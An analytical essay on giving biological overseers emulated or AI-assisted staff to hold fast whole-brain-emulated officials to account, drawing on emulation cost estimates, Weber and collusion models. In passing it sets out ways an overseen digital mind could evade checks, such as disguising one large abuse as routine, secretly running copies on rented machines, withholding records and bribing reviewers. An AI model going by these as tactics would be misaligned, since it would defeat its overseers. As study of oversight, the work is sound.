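# Giving human overseers emulated staff to close the expertise gap

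## Emulated officials and the people who would oversee them

A whole brain emulation is hypothetical software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. If emulations ever held public office, one could run a ministry or a regulator while its overseers (the legislators, judges and board members who must hold officials to account) were still biological people, who might be unable to follow its work. One proposal is to give these overseers emulated staff, or AI assistants not copied from any person, to examine the officials' decisions. This might restore accountability, or the overseers might end up having to trust their staff instead of the officials. The outcome depends partly on how emulations would work and what they would cost, and partly on what the people involved must do for officials to be held accountable.

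Building an emulation would take three kinds of work. Researchers would have to map the brain's wiring, which currently means fixing the tissue with chemicals, cutting it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, imaging every slice and tracing each neuron through the stack. This destroys the brain, so the person does not survive the scan. Researchers would also need to know the rules for how neurons respond to their inputs and how connections change with experience. These rules cannot be worked out from the wiring alone, and the evidence for them comes from recordings of living brains. Finally, someone would have to run the resulting model on a computer and connect it to a real or virtual body.

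*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, and calls a program that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for public office because a program trained on a minister's speeches might sound like the minister and still decide a new case in a way the minister never would.

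An emulated official would differ from a human one in four ways: it could be copied, run fast, restarted from a stored snapshot, and deleted. The economist Hanson (2016) gives the fullest treatment in *The Age of Em*, which imagines a society in which emulations are cheap. Anyone with spare hardware can copy an emulation onto it, and the copy starts with the same memories and habits and diverges from then on. All the copies of one original form a lineage, which Hanson calls a "clan". Emulations can afford to store a snapshot of themselves at least every five minutes of their own experienced time, and people can start identical copies from it later. Most emulations in his scenario are temporary copies that finish one short task and then end. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, adds that an emulation could save itself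 at a moment of peak productivity and reboot from disk whenever it began to feel different. She also remarks that "Big Brother" could use the same trick to hold someone's goals in place. Digital people would not die or physically age (80,000 Hours, *Whole brain emulation*), so an emulated official would have no natural end of term, although Hanson thinks minds would grow too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience.

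### What exists today

Nobody has emulated a human brain or is close to doing so. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Scientists have had a wiring diagram of them since 1986 and now have about ten, but the best recordings capture only half of the neurons. Models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviours.

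The fruit fly is the most advanced case. In 2024 a group at Berkeley ran a model with the measured wiring of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, and got activity that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, though the model did not fly, learn or socialise. Schons, who led the 2025 report, adds in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with the feeding response.

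The public heard bolder claims in 2026. In March a start-up, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected a fly brain model of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. According to the company, as relayed in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, sensory signals flow in, activity spreads through the wiring, and motor commands move the body. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had published only the code for the brain model, which rests on the 2024 work, and not the link to the body, which was the new part. Scientists then released a complete wiring map of a male fly's central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons according to Popular AI (2026) in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*. Hobbyists soon had "fly brains" playing Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026),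 in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demos whose source he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement and that flies have not been uploaded. He found that the Beat Saber model had been overtrained on one track and made little use of its visual input.

Larger brains are a long way behind. Scientists have densely reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and about the same volume of human cortex. The human sample is roughly a millionth of the whole brain, and they have fully proofread 104 of its neurons. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of biological time. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and used a fifth to a tenth as many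 synapses (the connections between neurons) as a real brain has.

Schons guesses that a convincing fly or larval-fish emulation could come within three to eight years. If that works, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic and gives the human date error bars of 20 to 50 years. Eon plans its mouse within two years, which is hard to square with his account of how much data is missing. Schons also expects the first human models to be generic, since researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Emulating a particular person, with that person's memories and character, is "another step up the speculation ladder", which is a further obstacle to emulated officials.

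### What one would cost to run

A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates running costs and, unusually, shows the working. PulseAugur's machine-made news listing, *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*, attributes it to the user djbinder. On the Effective Altruism Forum, djbinder is a biosecurity research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with a doctorate in physics and a previous post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Random Lives' *Damon Binder* describes the same career, so the author is very probably Binder. The memo takes most of its neuroscience from Zanichelli and colleagues. By the author's own account, the ideas and main argument are human work, written with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, while the appendices are "less polished and mostly Claude-written".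 The chip count comes from one of those appendices, so it is worth checking.

The calculation starts from 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, in a fairly detailed model that a computer updates 10,000 times a second. That takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second, 98 per cent of them on synapses. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that serves as the unit here, manages about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on this sort of work, which implies some 209,000 chips. Moving the synapse data in and out of memory at every step would push the number to between 400,000 and a million. The author then changes the assumptions:

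- The model gains long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that learning depends on. This roughly doubles both the computation and the memory. Without it the emulation could not form new memories, and the author expects plausible behaviour to last for seconds or minutes.
- The computer updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second, so this cuts the computation by a factor of 10 to 50.
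- The computer stores most numbers at half the usual precision.

After these changes, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, but memory becomes the limit. Storing the state of all the synapses takes about 3.5 petabytes, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the simulation needs roughly 40,000 chips. To reach the central estimate of 20,000 and the low estimate of 10,000, the author assumes that engineers could also delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has validated for simulations of this kind. The high estimate of 40,000 therefore depends on the fewest assumptions.

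The need to keep the chips synchronized limits how fast an emulation can run. The model advances a tenth of a millisecond at a time, and every chip must finish its share and exchange results before the next step begins. With 20,000 chips, each one needs about 11 microseconds of computation per step. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for messages. At ten times, it can take only 10, which is too short for the computation alone. The estimated maximum is therefore about five times human speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the central case costs $40,000 an hour to run. Each hour the emulation experiences therefore costs between $8,000 at five times human speed and $40,000 at human speed. The author compares this with $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time, and concludes, among other things, that biological people with AI tools would make emulated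 overseers unnecessary.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Schons arrives at a similar number of chips, 20,000, for a human brain modelled with the simplest possible neurons. He thinks even that would run slowly because the chips would spend most of their time moving data, so he would find the memo's estimate generous. However, chips will improve, and a smaller network trained to imitate the full emulation might need far less hardware. The memo's author accepts this for the next few seconds of behaviour but doubts it for the months or years of thinking an official would need.

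Earlier writers assumed that emulations would run much faster than humans. Hanson's typical emulation is a "kilo-em" that runs at a thousand times human speed. He takes the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed over a huge range, so a fast one costs no more per thought than a slow one. He expects political leaders to use this to run faster than the people they govern. Salamon discusses speedups of a hundred or a thousand times. At the higher speed, a country with a four-year lead in the technology could turn it into four thousand years of working time.

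The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two figures rest on different assumptions. Hanson assumes cheap emulations and explores the consequences, perhaps a century from now, while the memo's cost estimate for the first emulations is based on mid-2020s chips. Neither figure is a forecast for the decade in which an emulation might first run a government office, but both matter because a fivefold and a thousandfold difference in speed would affect oversight quite differently.

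### What the overseers would lose

Many later writers use the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An official who publishes a lot of data but whom nobody can question is therefore transparent but not accountable. An official who answers to a committee that can only criticise is not accountable either.

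Suppose a country hands its budget office to emulations. The director is an emulation of a respected treasury economist, and her nineteen analysts are copies of the same woman, so the whole office belongs to one lineage. Parliament lets the director move money between departments during the year. Her office works eight hours a day, five days a week, at five times human speed, and it makes 500 transfers a week with ten pages of reasons for each. A committee of nine biological legislators oversees it. The committee can summon the director, reverse a transfer and dismiss her. Each member can spare four hours a week. (At the memo's prices the office would cost $800,000 an hour, so the example takes it for granted that costs have fallen a long way.)

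The expertise gap between this committee and this office consists of gaps in volume, speed and skill, and each causes harm in a different place.

The volume of work weakens both explanation and questioning. The office works 4,000 hours a week and the committee 36. If the nine members divided the papers and spent all their time reading, at thirty pages an hour, they would get through about a fifth. The director has explained everything, in that the reasons are all on file. But the committee can only question what it has noticed, and about four transfers in five would go through without any member seeing them. Reading a random sample would tell the members something about the office's general standard, but little about a single transfer that somebody wanted to hide.

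Speed most weakens the committee's ability to impose consequences. Suppose the director moves money from flood defences to hospitals on a Monday, and the committee takes the matter up on Thursday, after three working days for its members and fifteen for the office. The hospitals may have signed contracts, and later transfers may depend on this one, so reversing it is harder than it would have been on Monday. Human governments live with similar delays. But at Hanson's thousandfold speed, a director who ran through a one-week recess without a break would experience about nineteen years, and the committee would be judging something she did half a career ago. Copying and deletion make this worse at any speed. The analyst who prepared the flood forecast may have been a temporary copy deleted the same afternoon, so the committee can't question anyone who remembers doing the work. And because the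 analysts are copies of the director, dismissing her and promoting one of them would put the same person back in charge.

The committee needs skill to judge decisions. Suppose its members pick out the flood transfer in time, and the director tells them that her forecast puts the risk of a bad winter low enough to justify the change. They can understand everything she says and still have no idea whether the forecast handles the river data properly. Their vote will have legal force, but they will have assessed only her reputation and manner. Legislators already face this difficulty with human experts, and an emulated expert is not obviously cleverer than the person scanned. But emulation could make the best experts far more common. Hanson expects competition to fill most jobs with copies of the thousand or so most productive people.

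The committee has one remedy that needs no staff, which is to order the office to run at human speed and make fifty transfers a week instead of five hundred. That would close the gap in speed and most of the gap in volume. But the country would lose much of what it gained by hiring emulations, and the members would still not know whether the flood forecast was good.

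## The argument that overseers need staff of the same kind

A committee that would rather not slow its officials down can hire help. Two older pieces of writing supply most of the case for hiring emulations in particular, though neither is about emulated officials. One is Max Weber's account of how rulers cope with expert civil servants, and the other is a remark by Carl Shulman about policing a society of emulations. Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

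1. Officials are accountable only if their overseers can judge whether the officials' decisions are good ones. Hearing the reasons and then voting is not enough.
2. Biological overseers cannot judge the decisions of emulated officials unaided.
3. Slowing the officials down, or having fewer of them, would cost too much or prove impossible to enforce.
4. Staff who keep up with the officials can judge the decisions, and can pass that judgement on in a form the overseers can use.
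5. Only emulations can keep up with emulations.

So the overseers need emulated staff.

The opening step asks for more than Bovens's definition strictly does, since a committee that votes on a hunch has in some sense passed judgement. People also often hold officials to account by results, and a committee needs no expertise to see that hospital queues have grown. Judging by results works where they come quickly and often. But suppose the budget director puts the risk of a serious flood this winter at 2 per cent when it is really 10. Nine winters in ten would still pass without a flood, so the committee would learn almost nothing from a dry one. Somebody has to examine the forecast itself for decisions like that.

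### Weber's dilettante

The worry that overseers cannot judge expert officials is at least a century old. It appears in *Economy and Society* by the German sociologist Max Weber, which his wife Marianne published in 1921/22, after his death. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe the book's picture of bureaucracy as an ideal type, or model, with a hierarchical, professional and rule-bound body of public servants at its core. In the chapter on bureaucracy (1968 translation), Weber writes that the political master always stands before the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert". He thinks this holds whether the master is a people that can remove officials, a parliament that can vote no confidence, an elected president or an absolute king, so the power to dismiss officials does not make up for a lack of expertise. His example is Frederick the Great, whose angry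 decrees abolishing serfdom came to nothing because Prussian officials ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas.

According to Weber, officials widen their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. They resist a parliament's attempts to gain expert knowledge by its own means, such as a right of investigation, because a badly informed parliament is weak. Rulers countered this advantage with standing councils of experts. The responsible expert submitted a position paper, the other members gave reasoned votes, and the ruler accepted or rejected the result. In this way, Weber writes, the ruler "keeps one expert in check by others".

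That is the nearest thing in Weber to the staff proposal, but he says nobody can tell in general whether rulers succeeded in fusing their specialists into a single body. He adds that councils caused friction and delay, and that rulers gave them up once they wanted quick and unified decisions. Emulations might remove the delay. A council running at five times human speed could fit eighty hours of deliberation between five o'clock one afternoon and nine the next morning.

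Weber also gives reasons to doubt that staff are the only remedy. He argues that being indispensable does not by itself make officials powerful, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies without being powerful. A constitutional king often controls his experts better than an absolute monarch does, because he can listen to public criticism of them. Private businesses know their own field better than officials do, because their mistakes cost them money. The firms that build flood walls would quickly tell the committee if they thought the director's forecast was wrong, though they would have a stake in the matter. But biological outside critics would fall behind emulated officials just as the committee does.

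Weber gives good support to the claim that lay overseers need their own experts. But the rulers he describes used human experts to check other human experts who worked at the same pace, so his account doesn't settle whether checkers must have the same kind of mind as those they check.

### Counting the hours

In an illustrative case, 100 emulated officials each work a 2,000-hour year at five times human speed, which makes 1,000,000 hours of work. Twenty biological overseers with other duties give 200 hours each, or 4,000 hours in total, so there are 250 hours of the officials' work for every hour of oversight. The speed comes from the cost memo, and the other figures are invented.

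At the memo's speed, emulation accounts for less of this ratio than staffing and hours do. There are five officials to each overseer, and each overseer works a tenth of a full year, so a hundred human officials would produce a ratio of 50 to 1. Emulating them multiplies that by five, to 250 to 1. At Hanson's thousandfold speed, the ratio would be 50,000 to 1.

If the overseers had staff who reviewed a tenth of the work, spending as long on each piece as it took to produce, the review would take 100,000 hours, or ten emulations running as fast as the officials. The overseers would still have only 4,000 hours to take in the findings, so each hour of their attention would have to cover 25 hours of review. If they did nothing but read, at thirty pages an hour, they would get through 120,000 pages, so the staff could write up little more than a page for each hour of checking.

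How useful it is to review a tenth of decisions depends on what the staff are looking for. Suppose they choose decisions at random and recognise every bad one they examine. An official who makes one bad decision has a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection. The chance that the staff miss every bad decision falls to about 35 per cent if she makes ten, and to about 10 per cent if she makes twenty-two. Random review is therefore likely to catch an official who repeatedly makes bad decisions, but it tends to miss a single large abuse. Staff would therefore want to concentrate on the biggest and oddest decisions, which would give a dishonest official a reason to make hers look ordinary.

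At $8,000 per emulated hour, the 100,000 hours of review cost $800 million a year. The office would cost $8 billion, and its hundred officials would occupy two million chips, a twentieth of the world stock that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* projects for the end of 2026. Fifty full-time human analysts could do the same review for $20 million, at the memo's figure of $200 an hour for a senior professional. So the volume of work is no reason to hire emulated staff at these prices.

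The hourly price of emulated staff would have to fall fortyfold before they broke even with human staff. But if a government is hiring emulated officials to save money, the price has presumably already fallen that far. Reviewing a tenth of the officials' work adds a tenth to the office's running cost whatever the price, so a country that can afford the officials can generally afford the staff.

### One transfer, from record to vote

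Fifty human analysts can supply enough hours of work, but they cannot divide a single case very far, because each has to absorb much the same record before saying anything useful about it. The better argument for fast staff is therefore that they can finish one case sooner. Suppose the committee in the flood transfer example now has staff, who start on the case on Monday morning, as soon as the director has moved the money. The hours below are again invented.

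| Step | Clock hours, emulated staff at five times speed | Clock hours, human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record: the office hands over river data, forecasting model, drafts and messages | 1 | 1 |
| Examination: a hydrologist and a budget analyst work side by side, 20 hours each | 4 | 20 |
| Summary: one of them reduces the findings to four pages, 5 hours | 1 | 5 |
| Recommendation: the staff agree what to advise, 5 hours | 1 | 5 |
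| Questions: members read the four pages and question the director | 2 | 2 |
| Vote: members debate and decide | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 34 |

Emulated staff finish on Monday afternoon and human staff late on Thursday. This is a real gain, because the committee could vote on Tuesday morning instead of Friday, perhaps before the hospitals have signed any contracts. Even faster staff would add less. At a thousand times human speed, the thirty hours of staff work take under two minutes, but the case still takes four hours. If the committee sits only on Thursday mornings, it cannot consider the finished recommendation for another three days.

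The committee also needs different things at each step. Getting the raw record depends more on the law than on the staff, because even a very fast examiner can't review drafts that the office withholds. Weber would have expected the office to try to withhold them. If the forecast's author was a temporary copy, the examiners have only what she wrote down. During the examination, the hydrologist reruns the forecast and gets a flood risk of 10 per cent, compared with the director's 2 per cent. The summary then condenses several hundred pages into four and leaves out most of what the examiners know. They recommend reversing the transfer until the office has redone its forecast.

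The members still cannot tell which forecast is right, but they can see that two experts disagree and ask the director to explain the difference. That is much easier for a lay person than judging the river model from scratch. If the examiners had agreed with her, the members would have had only that agreement to go on. The members need no expert to decide how much flood risk is worth accepting for better hospitals, which is a question the voters chose them to answer.

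The committee's time limits how often this can happen. If the staff examine a tenth of the week's 500 transfers, they bring the members fifty recommendations. Each member has four hours a week, which allows just under five minutes for each recommendation. If the flood case takes its full three hours, the other forty-nine get just over a minute each. So the claim that staff can pass on their judgement in a usable form holds for only a handful of cases a week, and the members would be approving the rest with little time to examine them.

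### Slower or fewer officials

A government could instead bring the officials' work down towards what the overseers can handle. In the illustration, various limits would have these effects:

| Arrangement | Hours of official work per overseer hour |
|---|---|
| 100 officials at five times speed, part-time overseers | 250 |
| 100 officials at human speed, part-time overseers | 50 |
| 20 officials at human speed, part-time overseers | 10 |
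| 100 officials at human speed, full-time overseers | 5 |
| 20 officials at human speed, full-time overseers | 1 |

Making the overseers full-time improves the ratio tenfold, more than the speed limit does, and costs about $7 million a year at $200 an hour. In the last row, the country has as many overseers as officials and gets 4 per cent of the work that the unrestricted office would have done, but the gap in skill would remain.

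*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's shared aims. Such a group can run fresh copies of its best worker and delete them afterwards. It would therefore be much more productive than emulations that want to survive, and would tend to crowd them out in an unregulated market. Shulman writes that governments might regulate this, "although enforcement might be difficult without emulation police officers". He adds that the police might themselves have to be superorganisms, so that their values stay stable.

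This remark is parenthetical, hedged with "might", and made without argument, so it is weak support. It also concerns emulations across a whole economy, running on private hardware and facing strong pressure to copy themselves. A government office is easier to monitor because the state owns the computers, and a biological engineer can compare the number of steps the simulation has run with the time elapsed. Shulman's difficulty returns if an official can secretly run extra copies of herself on machines rented elsewhere.

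Emulated police would also be dangerous. Shulman writes that a government could copy one trusted saved state until there was an observer for each of the other residents, then use these observers to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarianism. A country that used emulated police only to enforce a speed limit on its budget office would be taking a larger risk than the one it was trying to reduce.

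Shulman's economic objection to limits is more substantial. Regulating emulations would slow growth, and if economies were doubling every few weeks, a country without such rules could soon have far more economic and military power than its neighbours, which might then drop their own rules. A parliament can slow down its budget office without slowing the rest of the economy, but this reply is less convincing for a financial regulator. If the banks employ fast emulations, limiting the regulator's officials to human speed will help parliament understand the regulator but make it harder for the regulator to understand the banks.

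A delay rule would avoid much of this cost. Officials could think as fast as they liked, but any transfer above a certain size would take effect only after ten working days. The flood case takes 34 hours with human staff, well within that time. The committee would no longer need fast staff to act before the contracts were signed, though it would still need skilled ones. The rule suits spending decisions but works badly in emergencies, so an office that handles both would need exceptions, which officials might be tempted to stretch. For a budget office, a delay still looks better than either a speed limit or a large emulated staff, and it considerably weakens the claim that limits cost too much.

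### People with AI tools

The remaining claim, that only emulations can keep up with emulations, is the weakest of the five, and the memo's author, who prefers biological people with AI tools, rejects it. The memo considers four things that might distinguish an emulation from a purpose-built AI system:

- It carries over a particular person's identity and expertise.
- It has human values by construction.
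- Its abilities have known limits.
- People may trust it for social or political reasons, whatever its technical merits.

The author finds the last two unconvincing. Engineers can build predictable limits into an AI system more easily than they can get them by emulating a brain. Expensive emulations would also add little political legitimacy to an oversight body that could use biological people with AI assistance. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once.

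The author also doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI systems. Researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more effort into testing it. Small errors in an emulated brain's learning rules might change its personality much as long-term drug use does, and a bad scan could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

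Each of these points has a good reply. The risk that emulation distorts people applies first to the emulated officials, and a country that has put emulations in charge of its budget has already accepted that risk. The cost argument also applies to the officials as much as to the staff. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley 2019), a workshop summary, reports a similar doubt from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who compared using emulation to keep up with AI to helping horses compete with cars. If Tallinn is right, emulations would probably never hold the offices that these staff are meant to check.

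A country with emulated officials must therefore have had some reason to prefer them to AI systems, and the same reason might apply to the staff. The memo's best case for emulations is a world in which governments have agreed to halt the development of more capable AI. It puts the chance of both such a halt and emulations that are useful for safety at about 1 per cent, by multiplying two rough guesses of 10 per cent. In such a world, emulated staff might well be the best available. The memo also covers only the transition to advanced AI, while emulated government, if it ever came, could come much later.

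But a reason for preferring emulated officials doesn't necessarily apply to their staff. People might want a human mind to hold public power because they care who decides on flood defences and hospitals. Checking a river model involves no such power, so the committee has little reason to care what sort of mind does it, as long as the check is sound. Using a different kind of mind may even be an advantage, because if the emulation process introduced a systematic error into people's judgement, emulated staff could share it with the officials. A biological analyst or an AI assistant would be less likely to share that error.

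The flood case roughly shows what people with AI tools would have to achieve. An AI assistant might go through the record in minutes, and a biological hydrologist would then check what it found. The emulated staff took six hours from receiving the record to handing over a recommendation. If the hydrologist and her colleague also finish in six hours, the committee loses no time by doing without emulations. Even if the emulations ran a thousand times faster, the committee would lose only those six hours on each case, because its members' own part would take as long as before. This assumes that the hydrologist can properly check in an afternoon what would have taken her several days to work out, an assumption researchers have begun to test in experiments with AI assistants.

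## What changes when a layer of staff is added

Suppose that staff, human or emulated, can check the officials' work. The budget committee's members still can't follow either the director's office or their own staff, so they have to take the staff's word instead of the director's. That may still be a large improvement. Someone who cannot read a balance sheet would rather have her own accountant go through her business partner's books than rely on the partner. But the partner could bribe the accountant, and even an honest accountant could end up running her affairs. Economists have a model of each problem.

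### Paying staff to keep quiet

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of an organisation with three parties: a principal who owns or governs something, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent on the principal's behalf. The agent's output depends on how productive he is and how hard he works, but the principal sees only the output, so a productive agent can pass himself off as an unproductive one and work less. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the agent is and sometimes learns nothing. She cannot forge proof, but she can hide it and report that she found none. When she can prove that the agent has been coasting, he therefore has a reason to pay her to hide the proof.

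The principal prevents the sale by outbidding the agent. Leaving aside the wages and effort levels that the full model also works out, the condition is:

R ≥ k × G

G is what the agent would lose if the proof came out, so it is also the most the agent would pay to keep it hidden. R is the supervisor's reward for handing the proof over. The factor k, which economists often add to the basic model, is the share of a bribe's value left after the trouble of paying it in secret. Suppose the committee's staff find a message in which the budget director admits that she picked the 2 per cent flood risk to free up money for the hospitals. If exposure would cost her $50,000 and 60 per cent of a bribe's value is left, the committee must offer its staff at least $30,000 for handing the message over. It pays this every time staff bring in such proof, even though no one then pays a bribe. Two findings a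 week would cost about $3 million a year.

Emulation could greatly raise G. Because the director's analysts are her copies, a sensible committee would dismiss the whole lineage along with her, so all twenty members of the office stand to lose from the same message. If each would give up $50,000, the reward has to rise to $600,000. Harsher consequences for officials, which seem necessary for accountability, make it more expensive to keep the staff honest.

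The bribe need not be money. A temporary copy on the staff who expects to be deleted this evening may have no use for a salary but badly want another year of running time, which an official with spare hardware could offer her. The committee could offer the same, so the inequality still applies, but its members would have to know what their staff want.

An official could also bribe the staff before they look for evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel 2006) models an agent who can pay the supervisor to stop monitoring, so that no proof ever exists. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this kind of bribe if supervision costs little and is likely to find something. Otherwise it is harder to deal with than suppressed evidence, since a supervisor who never looked gives the same report as one who looked and found nothing. The committee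 could count the hours of computation its emulated staff spent on a case, but the count would not show whether they used those hours well.

The most serious limit on Tirole's remedy is his assumption that the supervisor cannot forge proof. Economists call information hard if whoever receives it can verify it, and soft if not. The director's message is fairly hard, because any member can read it. The hydrologist's estimate that the flood risk is 10 per cent is soft, because no member can check it. If the committee pays $30,000 for every finding against an official, the hydrologist has an incentive to adjust her assumptions until the forecast looks bad. Such rewards suit cases of hidden payments, deleted files and secret copies, but they could do more harm than good for disputed forecasts, where the committee most needed help.

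### Signing what the staff propose

Even staff who have not been bribed may want different things from the members. Aghion and Tirole (1997) analyse this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Following Weber, they trace the gap to information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will not want to if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

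In the model, a superior can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that she would rather do nothing than guess. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to him. If he chooses, she gets αB on average, and if she chooses, he gets βb. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the parties' aims agree. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost g_P(E), and he learns it with probability e, at a cost g_A(e). If she is informed, she picks her favourite. If she is uninformed and he is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

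u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

u_A = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

Each party puts in effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − αe)·B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)·b = g_A′(e)

According to the third equation, the superior investigates less when the subordinate is better informed and when she agrees with him more. According to the fourth, the subordinate works less when the superior is more likely to know the answer, because his proposal then matters less.

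This example applies the model to the committee with invented numbers. Without staff, the director's office makes the proposals, and its choice matches what the members would want in 60 per cent of cases. With staff, the members follow the staff's advice on whether to let a transfer stand, and that advice matches what they would want in 90 per cent of cases. The director's office and the staff are each informed 90 per cent of the time. The members' favourite outcome is worth 1 to them, and investigating reduces their payoff by 5E².

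| | Director's office proposes | Staff propose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the members, α | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance that members work out the case themselves, E | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Chance that the adviser settles it, (1 − E)e | 86% | 88% |
| Members' expected benefit, after costs | 0.55 | 0.81 |

The members are much better off with staff, and they investigate less than half as much as before. Both changes occur because the staff are more trustworthy than the director. The committee gets better decisions, but unelected staff do nearly all the judging that Bovens assigns to the forum.

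It may be a mistake for the committee to fight this. If members often overrule the staff's advice on river models, the fourth equation implies that the staff will put less work into the next case. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes, and closer watching improves behaviour. Members can therefore safely watch for bribes as closely as they like.

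Overload gives the staff even more power. If a superior has m subordinates and her cost depends on the total attention she gives them, then under the cost function above, the attention each one gets is inversely proportional to m. The same applies to a committee that reviews fifty recommendations a week.

Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole work out how long a superior should go on investigating a proposal when waiting delays its benefits. Ignoring interest, she should approve it at once if

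α / (1 − α) ≥ h × T

where T is how many days the decision will matter and h is the chance per day, at the start, that her own enquiries settle the question. Suppose the members have a 10 per cent chance a day of getting to the bottom of a forecast. They should then wave through the director's proposals if the benefits last 15 days or less. If the advice comes from their own staff, with α at 0.9, they should wave through anything that matters for up to 90 days. The ten-day delay rule changes this calculation, because the members lose nothing by enquiring while the money cannot move anyway. They would have to use the ten days, however. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners on a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they take no interest until the finished document arrives. Members who wait for a four-page summary are in much the same position.

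The model also predicts when staff will help their superiors understand the work. Suppose the staff could write a plain guide to the river model that would make it easier for members to check forecasts themselves, which would raise E. The staff gain from this only if β is greater than e, meaning that the members' own choices are more likely to suit the staff than the staff are to be informed and get their way. Staff who understand half the cases will share the guide if β is above 0.5, but staff who understand 95 per cent of them will share it only if β is above 0.95. So the skill for which a committee would hire emulated staff also gives them a reason to keep its members dependent. This assumes that staff care about getting their way. A hydrologist who just wants the members to understand would write the guide regardless, but a committee would be unwise to count on having hired one, and it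 could order its staff to write the guide.

### What human staff do with their influence

Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often superiors overrule subordinates can mislead, because subordinates tend not to make proposals they expect to be rejected. The best attempts to get around this problem come from studies of the US Supreme Court, where each justice employs a few young lawyers as clerks, usually for a year.

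Similar views among justices and their clerks are weak evidence that clerks influence justices, because justices choose people who think like them. Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, studying the politics of law clerks, found that judges' ideology correlates strongly with that of the clerks they hire. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the timing of hiring. Justices pick clerks before the term in which the clerks serve, so a justice's views can change between hiring and the cases. This helps to separate the clerks' effect on her votes from her own change of mind. The researchers measured the clerks' ideology by matching them to records of political donations.

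Bonica and colleagues found that Supreme Court clerks had a modest influence on votes overall and a substantial one in cases that were high-profile, legally significant or close. Their 2016 draft, *Do Law Clerks Influence Voting on the Supreme Court?*, estimated that a justice would cast about 4 per cent more conservative votes in a term with her most conservative clerks than in one with her most liberal clerks. For a justice who casts 35 conservative votes a term, that is one or two extra. An earlier study, *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, used the party politics of 532 former clerks and estimated a larger effect, roughly a third of that of the justices' own ideology. It controlled for the justices' preferences, but controls can miss some of the views a justice shares with the people she hires, so the Bonica design, which is based on hiring dates, deserves more weight.

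Bonica and colleagues found that clerks have more influence in cases the justices study closely than in dull cases they barely read. This doesn't fit well with a model in which justices simply sign what clerks propose, because clerks would then matter most in the dull cases. The researchers conclude that clerks persuade justices rather than being handed decisions. So staff can influence people who have studied a case closely, and making committee members study more cases would not remove that influence.

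Emulated staff may influence their overseers more than clerks influence justices. Justices are experts in the clerks' own subject and could do the work themselves with enough time, whereas members of a budget committee could not redo a river forecast in the time they are likely to have. The influence would probably come through rubber-stamping as well as persuasion. On the other hand, clerks' influence shows up in cases where politics matters, and a river model may involve less politics than a Supreme Court case. The 4 per cent is therefore no guide to the size of the effect for emulated staff, but the studies do show that staff with no formal power and a short stay in the job can change the votes of highly qualified people.

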